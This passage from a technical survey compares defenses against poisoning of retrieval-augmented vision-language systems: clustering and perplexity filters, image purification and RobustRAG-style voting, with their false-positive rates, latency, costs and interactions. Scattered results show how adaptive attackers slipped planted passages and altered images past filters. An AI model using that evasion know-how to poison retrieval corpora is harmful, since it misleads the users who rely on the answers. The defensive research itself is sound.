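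FES-RAG retrieves 100 documents, reranks them and splits the top 15 into passages of text and regions of images. A small selector model scores these fragments together with the remaining 85 documents, and the best five items go to the VLM. To train the selector, the researchers measured how much each fragment *f* helped a large VLM produce the correct answer *y* to a question *x*:

gain(f) = (log P(y | x, f) − log P(y | x)) / |y|

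where |y| is the length of the answer in tokens. A fragment with a gain above 0.2 counted as useful. The selector learned to predict that label from the question and the fragment alone.

On a multimodal fact-checking task, the VLM Qwen2.5-VL was 51% accurate without retrieval, 60% with the top three documents and 73% with FES-RAG. Across the four VLMs tested, FES-RAG improved accuracy by 8 to 20 percentage points over using the top three documents. A general-purpose reranker gained less, and on question answering with Qwen2.5-VL it lowered the CIDEr score, which measures overlap with reference answers, from 185.94 to 174.55. A reranker trained to judge relevance can still rank a document highly when it is on the right subject but lacks the answer.

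Selection can also shorten the context. Five FES-RAG items took up about as many tokens as three whole documents. On the same question-answering task, a single item scored 237.49, while three documents chosen by a document-level version of the method scored 218.62. With one item, the VLM processes far fewer tokens, but the selector must first score at least 100 candidates per query, so total compute may not fall.

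These gains don't show that FES-RAG would resist poisoning. A planted passage that repeats the user's question and states an answer looks like the kind of fragment the selector learned to prefer. An operator who already runs such a reranker for quality can include its time in the undefended system's running time, but should not assume it provides any protection.

### Loose and strict filters

A filter discards items, so its threshold matters more. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested several thresholds in a text-only pipeline. Passages planted for the same question tend to resemble one another, and GuardRAG uses this similarity to find them. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, drops near-duplicates and groups the rest by the distance between their embeddings. Among groups of three or more passages, it removes the one with the highest suspicion score, which rises with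 the group's relevance to the query, its size and its compactness.

GuardRAG merges groups whose distance is at most the threshold. A small threshold leaves most passages on their own, so the filter removes little, while a large one merges clean passages into the suspicious group. The adaptive version sets the threshold separately for each query. It sorts the passages' distances to their nearest neighbours and puts the threshold in the middle of the largest gap between them. If that threshold is above 0.702, it merges nothing.

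The table below gives results for five planted passages per question. Each cell lists the share of poison removed, then the share of clean passages removed.

| Text-only dataset | Fixed at 0.4 | Fixed at 0.5 | Fixed at 0.6 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 54% / 0% | 67% / 2% | 89% / 12% | 100% / 3% |
| Natural Questions | 48% / 0% | 64% / 0% | 85% / 8% | 100% / 6% |
| MS MARCO | 18% / 7% | 63% / 11% | 83% / 24% | 95% / 10% |

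Raising the fixed threshold removed more poison and, with one exception, more clean evidence. When the poison formed tight groups, the adaptive threshold removed more poison and less clean evidence than the fixed threshold of 0.6 in all three datasets. GuardRAG removed 72% of the planted passages when an attacker with feedback from the defense spread them out.

The adaptive filter removed more clean passages when the corpus was unpoisoned, discarding 11.4% of them, or 1.14 of every ten. Near-duplicate removal accounted for 0.34 of these and group removal for the other 0.80. The loss was probably higher because, without poison to form the most suspicious group, any group the filter removes must be clean. Accuracy with the filter was 90%, but Jiao and colleagues don't report accuracy on the same corpus without it, so the loss in accuracy is unknown.

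When paraphrases of correct passages were added to the clean corpus, the filter removed 35.6% of clean passages, and accuracy was 72%. Several sources with the same content in different words can look like a coordinated attack. A multimodal corpus with many similar photographs of one landmark might cause the same problem, though these tests used only text.

One of their examples shows how accuracy scores can miss the loss of genuine passages. The question asks which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted passages named Montgomery County, and four genuine ones named Lehigh County, the correct answer. GuardRAG merged all nine into one group and deleted it, leaving only a page of apartment listings. The language model still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from what it learned in training.

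### False positives and delay in text filters

In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) ran several text-only filters on the same retrieved passages. They used general, medical, financial and legal corpora of 21,000 to 33,530 documents, with ten candidates per query. They timed everything on a desktop processor without a GPU. The percentages below are averages over the four corpora, with up to five planted passages per question.

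| Text-only filter | What it looks for | Clean passages removed | Poison missed | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | Improbable wording | 0.3% | 65% | 503 ms |
| RAGuard | Improbable wording within a passage, unusual similarity to the query | 9.8% | 10% | 487 ms |
| DRS | Unusual embeddings | 10.3% | 80% | 0.4 ms |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Groups of similar passages | 24.4% | 0.3% | 125 ms |
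| RAGDefender | Groups of similar passages, shared terms | 5.7% | 12% | 19 ms |
| Contradiction checking | Passages that contradict one another | 42.0% | 92% | 7,258 ms |
| Duplicate removal | Copies and near-copies | 3.9% | 58% | 0.4 ms |
| Kumar and Sahaym's learned scorer | A combination of text and embedding features | 2.1% | 1% | 6 ms |

Contradiction checking lost the most clean passages, missed the most poison and added the most delay. It missed more poison than removing 42% of passages at random, which would have missed 58%. The method keeps the largest set of passages that do not contradict one another. If five planted passages all give the same false answer, they can form that set, and the filter then deletes the genuine passages that disagree. The method is slow because a model has to compare passages in pairs. Doubling the candidates from ten to twenty raises the number of pairs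 from 45 to 190, which roughly quadruples the work.

The rates behind these averages differ widely between corpora. TrustRAG's first stage removed 1.4% of clean passages from the medical corpus and 66.5% from the financial one. It uses the same fixed cut-offs for every corpus, and financial reports probably repeat enough stock phrasing to look suspicious. DRS sets its threshold to remove 1% of clean passages in calibration data, but removed 3.5% to 15.4% in the tests.

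An operator therefore has to measure the false-positive rate on the corpus the filter will protect, and to include unattacked queries. Kumar and Sahaym's rates come from questions an attacker had targeted. A filter that evaluates each passage separately should behave similarly on other questions, but one that detects groups of passages may not, as GuardRAG's higher rate on the clean corpus suggests.

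The two filters with the lowest false-positive rates in the table do not necessarily offer the best trade-off between losing clean evidence and blocking poison. The learned scorer removed just 2.1% of clean passages, but an attacker who knew about it got 97.7% of the poison past it. RAGuard's protection depended on how the attacker wrote the poison. On the general corpus, the planted passages began with the user's question. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted that question and changed nothing else, RAGuard's miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%, while its false-positive rate barely moved, from 6.5% to 6.1%.

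In another test, the medical poison was padded with shuffled words until it was as long as a normal document. The learned scorer still had an AUROC of 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the poison at its deployed threshold. With a new threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, it missed 32.1%. This recovered most of the lost protection but removed more clean passages.

### What a 2.1% false-positive rate means for a query

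A small rate per item adds up over a set of results. If a filter wrongly removes each clean item with probability 0.021, and the errors are independent, the chance that a set of five clean items loses at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.021)⁵ ≈ 0.10

or about one query in ten. At RAGDefender's average rate of 5.7%, the same formula gives about 25%, and at the 24.4% of TrustRAG's first stage it gives about 75%.

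Losing an item does not always mean losing the answer. If only one of the five items is relevant, the chance of losing it is still 2.1%.

Independent errors are a poor assumption for filters that remove whole groups of items. At a false-positive rate of 2.1%, a filter deletes about 105 clean items over 1,000 queries with five clean results each. If the errors were independent, they would affect about 101 queries, nearly all of which would lose a single item. If the filter always deleted three items from the same query, it would affect only 35 queries, but each would lose three of its five clean results. The average false-positive rate is the same in both cases, so an evaluation should also give the share of queries that lose every relevant item.

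### Filters for images

There are far fewer measurements of this kind for images. Liang and colleagues tested two filters on 180 of their poisoned images, in which an image-editing model had changed a detail such as a colour or a sign. The first filter, TruFor, looks for signs of image manipulation. At its default threshold of 0.5, it blocked 7 of the images (3.89%), and the average suspicion score was 0.11.

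The second filter worked on captions. One model described the image, another checked the description for attempts to manipulate the system, and a third checked its facts against the web. This blocked 41 images (22.78%). Most of the others got through because a general caption tends to omit the altered detail. For example, "a rooster in a farmyard" is true even if the attacker has changed the number of toes.

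The tests did not measure how many clean images either filter would block, which makes even the 22.78% hard to interpret. If the caption check also blocked 20% of clean images, perhaps because the web has no information about what an ordinary snapshot shows, it would be little better than deleting images at random. It would also require heavy computation at ingestion. With one model call for each of the three steps, the 335,135 OVEN images that Liu and colleagues purified would need about a million calls, plus the web searches.

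An image can also be checked against other retrieved items instead of its own caption. IRAG, which Luo and colleagues presented at the ACM Web Conference in 2026, uses several references for each query and combines image-text matching with a step that separates hazardous items. *DSPrompt* notes that this depends on redundant references. The retriever must therefore supply several items on the same subject, which lengthens the context if they all go to the VLM. If an obscure aircraft has only one entry in the corpus, there may be nothing to compare that entry with.

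## What does aggregating over retrieved items cost?

Aggregation limits how much any single retrieved item can influence the answer, without having to identify which items are poisoned, as a filter must. In its strict form, aggregation prevents the VLM from processing the evidence together and requires many more model calls.

### One answer per item, then a vote

The standard example is RobustRAG, a text-only defense that Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Shereen and colleagues describe two variants. Both have the language model answer from each retrieved passage alone, but they combine the answers differently.

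In the keyword variant, the system extracts the main words from each answer, counts how many answers contain each word and drops words whose count is below a threshold. The model then writes a final answer from the question and the remaining words. Suppose the retriever returns five items for the question about the airliner's developer. Three lead to "Boeing", an irrelevant one leads to "I don't know", and a planted one leads to "Aerovision". With a threshold of two, the system keeps only "Boeing".

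The other variant combines the answers while the model is still writing them. For each new token, the system gets one probability distribution per passage, averages the distributions, picks a token and adds it to every prompt. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services provide only in part.

### What the certificate guarantees

For a given question, RobustRAG certifies a minimum answer quality that holds whatever the attacker writes, provided that at most *p* of the *k* retrieved passages are poisoned.

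The core of the argument is a count. Take the top-k results as they would be without an attack. Let *c* be the number of isolated answers that contain the right word, and *w* the highest number that contain any one wrong word. An attacker who gets *p* items into the top-k pushes out *p* clean ones. The right word then appears in at least c − p answers and any wrong word in at most w + p, so the right word stays ahead if

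c − w > 2p

If no clean item leads to the wrong word, the system needs three supporting items to withstand one poisoned item, and eleven to withstand five. In the averaging variant, each of the k passages can change a token's average probability by at most 1/k, so with p poisoned passages the leading token is safe if its lead is more than 2p/k. With one poisoned passage out of ten, this guarantee requires a lead of more than 20 percentage points at every token of the answer.

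This count doesn't depend on the items being text, so the same guarantee would hold for a vote over image-text pairs. But the guarantee requires several items that each support the answer on their own. If a corpus has a single entry on the Boeing 707, *c* is 1 (unless the VLM recognises the plane anyway), and one planted pair voids the guarantee. The bound also applies to the poisoned share of the retrieved items, so it gives no protection against Liu and colleagues' dirty-label attack, which filled all of the top three positions.

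In text-only tests, protection faded as the poison approached half of the results. Jiao and colleagues gave RobustRAG ten passages per question from three datasets. With Llama-2-13B and three poisoned passages, it reduced ASR from 68–74% to 20–33%. With five poisoned passages, ASR was 62–76%, compared with 77–87% for the undefended system. With GPT-4o and three poisoned passages, RobustRAG made almost no difference: ASR was 24–30% with it and 22–32% without it. A stronger model may already discount passages that disagree with the rest when it reads all ten together, so the vote has fewer errors to correct.

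### Questions that need two images

Suppose a museum owns two Boeing 707s, one with a red tail and one with a blue tail, and the corpus has one photograph of each. A user asks whether the tails are the same colour. A VLM that receives both photographs can answer "no", but a VLM that receives either photograph alone can only report the colour of that tail or decline to answer.

The vote then has one answer with "red" and one with "blue". A threshold of two discards both words, so the final call receives neither colour. With a threshold of one, both words would survive and the model could work out that the colours differ, but a word that appears in only one poisoned answer would survive too. A threshold high enough to block a single poisoned item therefore also discards evidence that only one item provides.

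Grouping the items has limited benefit. If the system splits six retrieved items into three random pairs, the two photographs are paired only one time in five, and even then the right answer gets one vote out of three. If the system instead tries all 15 possible pairs, only one contains both photographs, while a single poisoned item appears in five, so the poison could outvote the correct answer by five to one.

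The effect on clean accuracy depends on how many questions are like this. If they make up a fifth of traffic and the undefended system gets 90% of them right, getting them all wrong would lower clean accuracy by 18 percentage points. Accuracy should fall much less on questions with a short answer that several items repeat.

Shereen and colleagues write that the papers introducing RobustRAG and TrustRAG both report significant drops in performance on benign data. Those results are for text corpora. Jiao and colleagues tested RobustRAG only on poisoned results, so their comparison doesn't measure how much its performance drops on benign data.

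### Calls, tokens and waiting time

Isolation replaces one call with *k* calls, each of which repeats the user's question, and the keyword variant adds a final call to write the answer. Repeating the question takes very little compute if it is a line of text, but much more if it includes an uploaded photograph.

The table assumes 1,000 visual tokens per image, 200 tokens of text per item and 50 tokens for the question. The user has uploaded a photograph, and the final call contains that photograph, the question and 50 tokens of keywords. The counts exclude output tokens.

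| Items retrieved | Calls, one prompt | Input tokens, one prompt | Calls, isolated | Input tokens, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4,650 | 4 | 7,850 |
| 5 | 1 | 7,050 | 6 | 12,350 |
| 10 | 1 | 13,050 | 11 | 23,600 |
| 20 | 1 | 25,050 | 21 | 46,100 |

With ten items, isolation uses 81% more input tokens. If the question came without a photograph, the increase would be under 5%. An operator can reduce the overhead by putting the photograph and question first in every prompt, since some serving software can process a shared opening once and reuse the result.

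The number of visual tokens varies a lot between models. *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) reports that with GPT-4o mini, adding a single image raised the average from 620 to 3,412 tokens per query. Defenses that poll several models, or that answer repeatedly with one item left out each time, also multiply the number of calls.

Aggregating over isolated calls can increase total compute while shortening the user's wait. Suppose a GPU reads 5,000 tokens per second and takes one second to write a short answer. Without the defense, a single call with ten items in the prompt takes about 3.6 seconds. With it, each of the ten isolated calls takes 1.45 seconds and the final call takes 1.2, so running all eleven in sequence takes 15.7 seconds. If the first ten run at once on ten GPUs, the user waits only 2.7 seconds, less than without the defense, but the operator still uses 15.7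 GPU-seconds. Processing the ten prompts as a batch on one GPU would probably give a wait between 2.7 and 15.7 seconds.

A query that makes parallel calls also has to wait for the slowest one. If 5% of calls are slow, independently of one another, about 40% of queries that make ten calls will have at least one slow call. An aggregation defense can therefore have low median latency but high 95th-percentile latency. The averaging variant is more affected, because all ten calls have to finish each token before any can start the next.

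### Measured running times

The published timings of RobustRAG come from *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025), which proposed a competing defense, RAGDefender. RAGDefender is the text filter that removed 5.7% of clean passages in Kumar and Sahaym's tests. Kim, Lee and Koo timed both defenses on questions from Natural Questions, with one poisoned passage for every clean one. The open models ran on a single Quadro RTX 8000 GPU.

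| Model (text-only) | RobustRAG | RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 10.8 s | 0.76 s |
| LLaMA-13B | 23.4 s | 0.78 s |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.2 s | 0.77 s |
| Vicuna-13B | 9.8 s | 0.78 s |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.3 s | 0.77 s |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 s | 0.78 s |

Kim and colleagues conclude that RAGDefender is about 12 times faster on average. However, its time hardly changes between models, even though LLaMA-13B should take longer to write an answer than LLaMA-7B. Their memory comparison also lists no GPU use for RAGDefender, although generating the answer would normally require one. RAGDefender's 0.76 seconds therefore probably covers only the filter, whereas RobustRAG's 10.8 seconds includes writing the answers. A fairer comparison would add the time of one ordinary call to RAGDefender's figure, which would shrink the gap but probably not close it.

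The dollar costs in the same comparison are even harder to use. The paper reports $59.00 "per iteration" for RobustRAG with GPT-4o and describes measuring API use over 100 inferences. Even if the $59 covers 100 queries, each query costs 59 cents. Jiao and colleagues counted 1,476 tokens per query for RobustRAG, which would cost about 1.5 cents at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens.

Jiao and colleagues timed four text-only defenses, including their own GuardRAG, on two RTX 4090 GPUs. ReliabilityRAG (Shen et al., 2025) uses a contradiction check like the one described earlier but gives priority to documents from more reliable sources. InstructRAG has the model explain how the retrieved passages relate to the question before it answers.

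| Defense (text-only) | Time per query | Model tokens per query |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | 12.0 s | 1,476 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 11.3 s | 1,979 |
| GuardRAG | 7.7 s | 408 |
| InstructRAG | 1.6 s | 1,466 |

RobustRAG and InstructRAG used almost the same number of tokens, but RobustRAG took seven times as long. Most of the difference probably comes from RobustRAG making more separate calls, which a token count doesn't measure. GuardRAG took 7.7 seconds even though it makes no extra model calls and sends the fewest tokens, so most of its time must go to something other than reading the prompt, perhaps computing embeddings.

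The two papers report similar times for RobustRAG, 10.8 and 12.0 seconds, but their hardware differed and their models may have too, so the similarity may be partly luck. Neither table includes an undefended system, so the tables show how RobustRAG compares with competing methods but not how much delay it adds.

### Retrieving more images to dilute the poison

Another approach is to retrieve more items and put them all into one prompt, in the hope that the clean ones outweigh the poisoned ones. This takes much less compute because it needs only one call, and the VLM can still combine evidence from several images. But it has no robustness certificate, since nothing limits how strongly one image can affect the answer.

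Shereen and colleagues tested this on their page-image system, with a single poisoned page in the corpus. They increased the number of retrieved pages from one to five and measured how closely the answer matched the attacker's text. A score of 1 means a word-for-word match, and unrelated answers score around zero.

With the retriever CLIP and the small VLM SmolVLM, an attack on a single query scored 1.00 with one page in the prompt and −0.05 with five. The attacker had designed the attack's image for a prompt with no other pages. When the attacker instead prepared for five pages, using a tenth of the corpus to simulate the other four, the attack averaged 0.57 with five pages, and the best run reached 1.00. The attack meant to affect every query similarly scored 0.93 with one page, −0.02 with five, and 0.54 with five after the attacker adapted.

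With the retrievers ColPali and GME, even the adapted attacks scored at most 0.02 on average with five retrieved pages. But retrieving more pages let the poison in more often. In the single-query attack, the poisoned page reached the top five in 80–100% of runs with ColPali and in every run with GME, much more often than it ranked first. Dilution therefore depends on the VLM ignoring a poisoned page that it receives more often. With majority voting, the same page could have affected only one answer in five, and Shereen and colleagues acknowledge that voting would easily catch their single-image attack.

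On a clean corpus, the extra pages made the VLM more likely to receive the evidence. The table shows the five-page figures beside the one-page figures from the earlier retriever comparison.

| Retriever (multimodal) | Relevant page found, one page retrieved | Relevant page found, five pages retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 21% | 44% |
| ColPali | 67% | 98% |
| GME | 58% | 94% |

Retrieving five pages instead of one is one of the few defenses that can improve recall. Answers may not improve, however, because the four extra pages could distract a small VLM. The paper does not report clean answer accuracy with five pages. At 1,000 visual tokens per page, the extra pages add 4,000 tokens to every query.

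### Choosing between memory, text and all the evidence

Another multimodal approach produces a few answers from different kinds of evidence and picks one. Eletter and colleagues tested it on QIMG-7, a set of 110 questions that need answers several sentences long, such as short biographies. Each question comes with five text passages and one image. They rewrote the passages to include false information and altered the images or their captions in seven ways, such as printing a false claim across the picture. Pairing clean or polluted text with a clean image or one of the seven polluted versions gives 16 conditions per question.

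This test has no retriever, so it measures only what happens after the poison has been retrieved. A language model compares each answer with trusted evidence and scores it as supported (1), partially supported (0.5), uncertain (0.25) or unsupported (0). The averages are therefore not quite the same as accuracy.

The proposed defense, source-aware trust resolution (SATR), has the VLM answer three times, once from memory, once from the text alone, and once from the text and image together. In the Field-Selector variant, a fourth call receives the question, the passages, the image's caption and the three answers, then rates the text and recommends an answer. If it rates the text as weak, suspicious or conflicting, the system uses the answer from memory. Otherwise, the system follows the recommendation.

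The results below are for GPT-4o mini. Each score is an average over clean and polluted images, and the balanced score is the mean of the two columns before it.

| Method (multimodal test) | Clean text | Polluted text | Balanced | Calls | Tokens per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.768 | 0.765 | 0.766 | 1 | 206 |
| Text only | 0.920 | 0.430 | 0.675 | 1 | 620 |
| Text and image | 0.908 | 0.490 | 0.699 | 1 | 3,412 |
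| Answer-Consensus | 0.908 | 0.481 | 0.695 | 3 | 4,238 |
| TextTrust | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.800 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Field-Selector | 0.881 | 0.751 | 0.816 | 4 | 5,786 |

Answer-Consensus is the closest of these to RobustRAG. It takes the same three answers and picks the one whose wording is most similar to the other two. It gave no protection, probably because two of the three answers come from the same polluted passages, and isolation only helps if the answers draw on separate evidence.

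Field-Selector scored 26 points higher than using all the evidence on polluted text and 2.7 points lower on clean text. The two methods scored the same, 0.904, when both text and image were clean, so the loss seems to come from conditions where only the image was polluted. In one such case, a related SATR variant was asked about Ernst & Young and given accurate passages and an image with a false caption. It fell back on memory and declined to answer, although using all the evidence gave the correct answer.

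Field-Selector's protection comes almost entirely from ignoring the retrieved text and answering from memory. It used the answer from memory in 98.9% of cases with polluted text and 19.1% of cases with clean text. This works well here because GPT-4o mini could answer most of the questions without retrieval. Its answers from memory scored about 0.96 on LongFact, the source of 50 of the questions. On the biographies they scored only about 0.63, and so did Field-Selector when the text was polluted. For the kind of obscure question that people build retrieval systems to answer, answering from memory would mostly replace the attacker's answer with a different wrong one or a refusal.

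The effect on utility also depends on how well the model judges evidence. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Field-Selector raised the polluted-text score from 0.287 to 0.607 but lowered the clean-text score from 0.845 to 0.611. With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, it raised the clean-text score from 0.633 to 0.748 but lowered the polluted-text score from 0.376 to 0.255, so the defense made the system easier to mislead.

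TextTrust gets most of the benefit for much less money. It makes one call to judge the passages, then answers either from the text or from memory, and never uses the image. Its balanced score is 1.5 points below Field-Selector's, a gap whose 95% confidence interval includes zero. Eletter and colleagues estimate its cost at $0.23 per 1,000 queries, against $1.14 for Field-Selector and $0.56 for the undefended system with images. TextTrust is cheaper than the undefended system because it leaves out the image, and it still scores well because the images hardly mattered in this test. With clean text, polluting the image changed the average score by at most 2.6 points for any of the four image-using methods compared. A system that discards images would have no evidence for a question like the one about the two tails.

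Eletter and colleagues did not measure latency. Field-Selector's first three calls can run at the same time, but the fourth depends on their answers, so the user waits for the slowest of the three and then for the selector. TextTrust makes its two calls in sequence, though both are short.

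## How do the costs of several defenses combine?

An operator who expects both clean-label and dirty-label poison might purify the images, filter the search results and vote over the results that remain. Part of the combined utility loss can be calculated from the loss each defense causes on its own. The rest depends on how each defense changes the input to the next.

### How many clean items survive two filters?

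Suppose one filter removes a share f₁ of clean items, another removes f₂, and *o* is the share that both would remove. The share that survives both filters is 1 − f₁ − f₂ + *o*, because adding the two rates counts the overlap twice. The table illustrates this with the rates of two text filters, 24.4% for TrustRAG's first stage and 5.7% for RAGDefender.

| How the errors relate | Surviving share | With rates of 0.244 and 0.057 |
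|---|---|---|
| Independent | (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) | 71.3% |
| Full overlap | 1 − max(f₁, f₂) | 75.6% |
| No overlap | 1 − f₁ − f₂ | 69.9% |

The best and worst cases differ by only 5.7 points, the smaller of the two rates. If one filter makes few mistakes, the combined rate changes little whether or not those mistakes coincide with the other filter's.

These bounds assume that each filter flags the same items whether or not the other is running. TrustRAG's first stage and RAGDefender both look for groups of similar passages among the search results, so if the first removes part of a group, the second may remove more or fewer passages than it would alone. The exact share of clean items that pass both filters is (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂′), where f₂′ is the second filter's false-positive rate on the items the first leaves. Measuring f₂′ requires running the two filters together.

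The bounds can also expose inconsistent results. RAGuard removes a passage if any one of three tests flags it, so adding a test can never reduce the number of removals. Yet *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), the text-only paper that introduced RAGuard, reports that two of the tests removed 40.0% of clean passages on Natural Questions and all three removed 2.8%. This is impossible with the same passages and thresholds, so something besides the added test must have changed between the runs. The two figures therefore can't be used to estimate how many more clean passages the third test removes.

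Adding filters can lower the miss rate, because a poisoned item has to get past all of them. The same paper bounds RAGuard's combined miss rate by multiplying the miss rates of its three tests. This bound is valid only if passages that pass one test are no more likely to pass the others. With miss rates of 10% and 20%, two filters together miss 2% of the poison if their misses are independent and 10% if they overlap completely. An adaptive attacker writes poison to pass both filters, which pushes the combined rate towards 10%. A second filter may therefore add almost its full false-positive rate to the total while providing little extra protection.

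### From lost items to wrong answers

Losing 28.7% of clean items doesn't mean losing 28.7% of correct answers. Write *r* for the share of questions whose evidence survives, a₁ for the accuracy when the VLM receives that evidence and a₀ for the accuracy when it doesn't. Then

accuracy = r·a₁ + (1 − r)·a₀

and if *r* falls from 1 to 0.713, accuracy falls by 0.287 × (a₁ − a₀).

Both accuracies depend on the model. In Liu and colleagues' multimodal tests on OVEN, the retriever found the right item for every question, but accuracy ranged from 0.66 with Claude 3 Haiku to 0.88 with GPT-4o. a₀ depends on what the VLM already knows. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports GPT-4o's scores with and without clean retrieval on several multimodal medical tasks. Retrieval raised the score from 87.41% to 88.65% on one measure and from 8.33% to 79.05% on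 another. The same loss of evidence would lower the score by about 0.4 points on the first measure and 20 on the second. This calculation assumes that a VLM that has lost the right item does as well as one with no retrieval, so it underestimates the loss if the remaining items mislead the VLM.

Redundant evidence reduces the damage. If each relevant item survives independently with probability 0.713, and any one of three is enough to answer a question, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.287³, or 97.6%. If the question needs two particular items, as with the museum's two aircraft tails, the chance that both survive is 0.713², or 50.8%.

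Evidence can also reach the model by a route the filter doesn't cover. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a text-only system that answers from passages and from a graph of facts extracted from them. A filter withheld every passage of a genuine amendment because nobody had registered the document. The system still answered 17 of 20 questions about the amendment correctly, compared with 16 when the document was registered, because the graph carried the amendment's wording into the prompt. Poisoned text also reached the prompt through the graph.

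*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) reports lost evidence and lost accuracy separately for a text-only chat agent that stores memories of past conversations. A language model checked each retrieved memory and dropped those it rated untrustworthy. Although no memories had been poisoned, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to +3.8, so a loss of two points remains possible. In a sample of 50 dropped memories, 26 were relevant to the question, and a correct answer became wrong in only 3 of those 26 cases.

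### Seconds, model calls and GPU-hours

When each stage waits for the one before it, the delays add:

T = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

Stages that run in parallel take as long as the slowest one, max(t₁, …, tₙ), plus any time needed to combine their results. When stages run one after another, their average delays add, even if the same queries are slow at every stage. Their 95th-percentile delays generally don't add, so an evaluation has to measure that percentile on the whole stack.

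An added defense stage matters less to users when the answer takes longer to write. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), a text-only system took 1,912 milliseconds per query, of which the language model used 1,866. The defense took between 5 and 35 milliseconds, so a second one like it would add less than 2% to the total time. By contrast, the multimodal reranker timed in *DSPrompt* tripled the time per query.

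Two filters that judge each item separately can run in parallel. They delete the same items as they would in series, but use more compute because neither skips the items the other removes. A keyword vote could also start before a filter finishes, if the system discards the answers from items the filter rejects. The averaging variant can't start early, because every item influences each token as the model writes it.

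When defenses run in series, an early filter can make later stages faster by reducing *k*. The time saved is largest when the later stage compares items in pairs. The contradiction check that Kumar and Sahaym timed on text took 7.3 seconds for ten passages, which form 45 pairs. If a faster filter first removed three passages, 21 pairs would remain, and the check would take about 3.4 seconds if its time is proportional to the number of pairs. TrustRAG's first stage takes 0.125 seconds, so running it first would save nearly four seconds. But on an unattacked query all three removed passages are clean, so the system saves time by discarding evidence. If it fetches replacements, it loses that saving.

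Work done once on the corpus needs separate accounting. If a stack needs *C* GPU-seconds of preparation and *g* GPU-seconds per query, and answers *V* queries before the preparation has to be repeated, its average compute per query is

G = C / V + g

Liu and colleagues' purification run takes about 331,000 GPU-seconds, which is 3.3 per query when spread over 100,000 queries and 0.33 over a million. It adds nothing to *T*. If the corpus grows, *C* also includes processing the items added during that period. Two corpus-wide defenses can share some of this work. For example, an operator who purifies the images and replaces the encoder at the same time computes new embeddings only once.

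An ingestion filter that deletes a good item removes it for every later question, while a query-time filter that drops the item can still keep it for a later question, but only if its decision can change. Bhowmik's filter evaluated each memory without reference to the question, and it dropped each memory it rejected 2.4 times on average.

### When is the whole worse than the sum?

Two defenses interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For any metric *M*, with defenses A and B,

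I = [M(both) − M(neither)] − [M(A) − M(neither)] − [M(B) − M(neither)]

which simplifies to M(both) − M(A) − M(B) + M(neither). Suppose clean accuracy is 90% with neither defense, 86% with A, 85% with B and 76% with both. The separate losses are 4 and 5 points, the joint loss is 14, and the interaction is −5 points. He uses an equivalent definition and found an interaction of about −29 points in accuracy under attack between a text-only retrieval filter and a check of the answer's citations.

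For the recall of two filters that judge items separately, *I* equals the overlap *o*, so it's never negative. The interaction for accuracy can still be negative. Suppose the corpus names the developer of the Boeing 707 in two places, a captioned photograph and a scanned brochure. One filter wrongly removes the photograph because its caption is vague, and the other wrongly removes the brochure because scans look tampered with. Either filter alone leaves one copy of the answer, so separate tests would show no harm, but using both filters removes the answer from the corpus.

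Attack success rate (ASR) needs more care because it can't fall below zero. If ASR is 90% without a defense and 20% with either A or B alone, the separate reductions add up to 140 points. If A and B stop attacks independently, using both leaves an ASR of 0.9 × (0.2/0.9)², or 4.4%, which is a reduction of 85.6 points. The interaction is then +54.4 points, even though neither defense interferes with the other. It is more informative to compare the measured ASR with 4.4%. An ASR above 4.4% suggests that the two defenses miss the same attacks or interfere with each other.

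Measuring the interaction between two defenses takes four runs, and a full factorial test of three defenses takes eight. The interaction estimate is also noisier than a single accuracy figure. With 50 questions per run and accuracy near 80%, each accuracy has a standard error of about 5.7 points. If the four runs use different questions, the interaction has a standard error of about 11 points, so an interaction smaller than roughly 22 points could be due to chance. Using the same questions in every run usually reduces the noise.

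### Does the order matter?

Two filters that score each item separately against fixed thresholds remove the same items in total, whichever runs first. For most other combinations, the order affects the result. The effects of purification described here are predictions based on how the parts work, not measurements.

A purifier changes image embeddings, so a threshold fitted on unpurified images no longer has the false-positive rate it was set for. Suppose a filter removes items whose image and caption match poorly, the matching scores of clean items follow a normal distribution, and the threshold removes the lowest 5.7% of them. The same threshold removes 14% of clean items if purification lowers every score by half a standard deviation, and 28% if it lowers every score by a full standard deviation. Refitting the threshold on purified images restores the false-positive rate, but the filter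 may then miss more poison.

Purification can also remove the signal a filter relies on, so a detector of pixel perturbations should run on the original images. The same probably applies to a caption check against the clean-label attack. The attack's pixel changes may make an image match its own caption less well, and purification would undo that mismatch.

Filtering before a vote can remove poisoned items, but it can also leave too few clean ones. As explained earlier, the vote needs at least three supporting items to guarantee the right answer against one poisoned item. If exactly three items support the answer and a filter removes each clean item independently with probability 5.7%, all three survive for 84% of questions. With the two text filters from the start of this section, that falls to 36%. RobustRAG's averaging variant already shrinks the vote by itself. As introduced for text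 in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), it discards passages for which the model is likely to answer "I don't know".

A filter that judges items as a group can also break the guarantee. The proof assumes that an attacker with *p* retrieved items displaces at most *p* clean ones. If planted items can make the filter delete a whole group of clean passages, the attacker removes more votes than the proof allows. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) ran a filter before RobustRAG's keyword vote in text-only tests and cautions that the vote's weaknesses may still limit accuracy.

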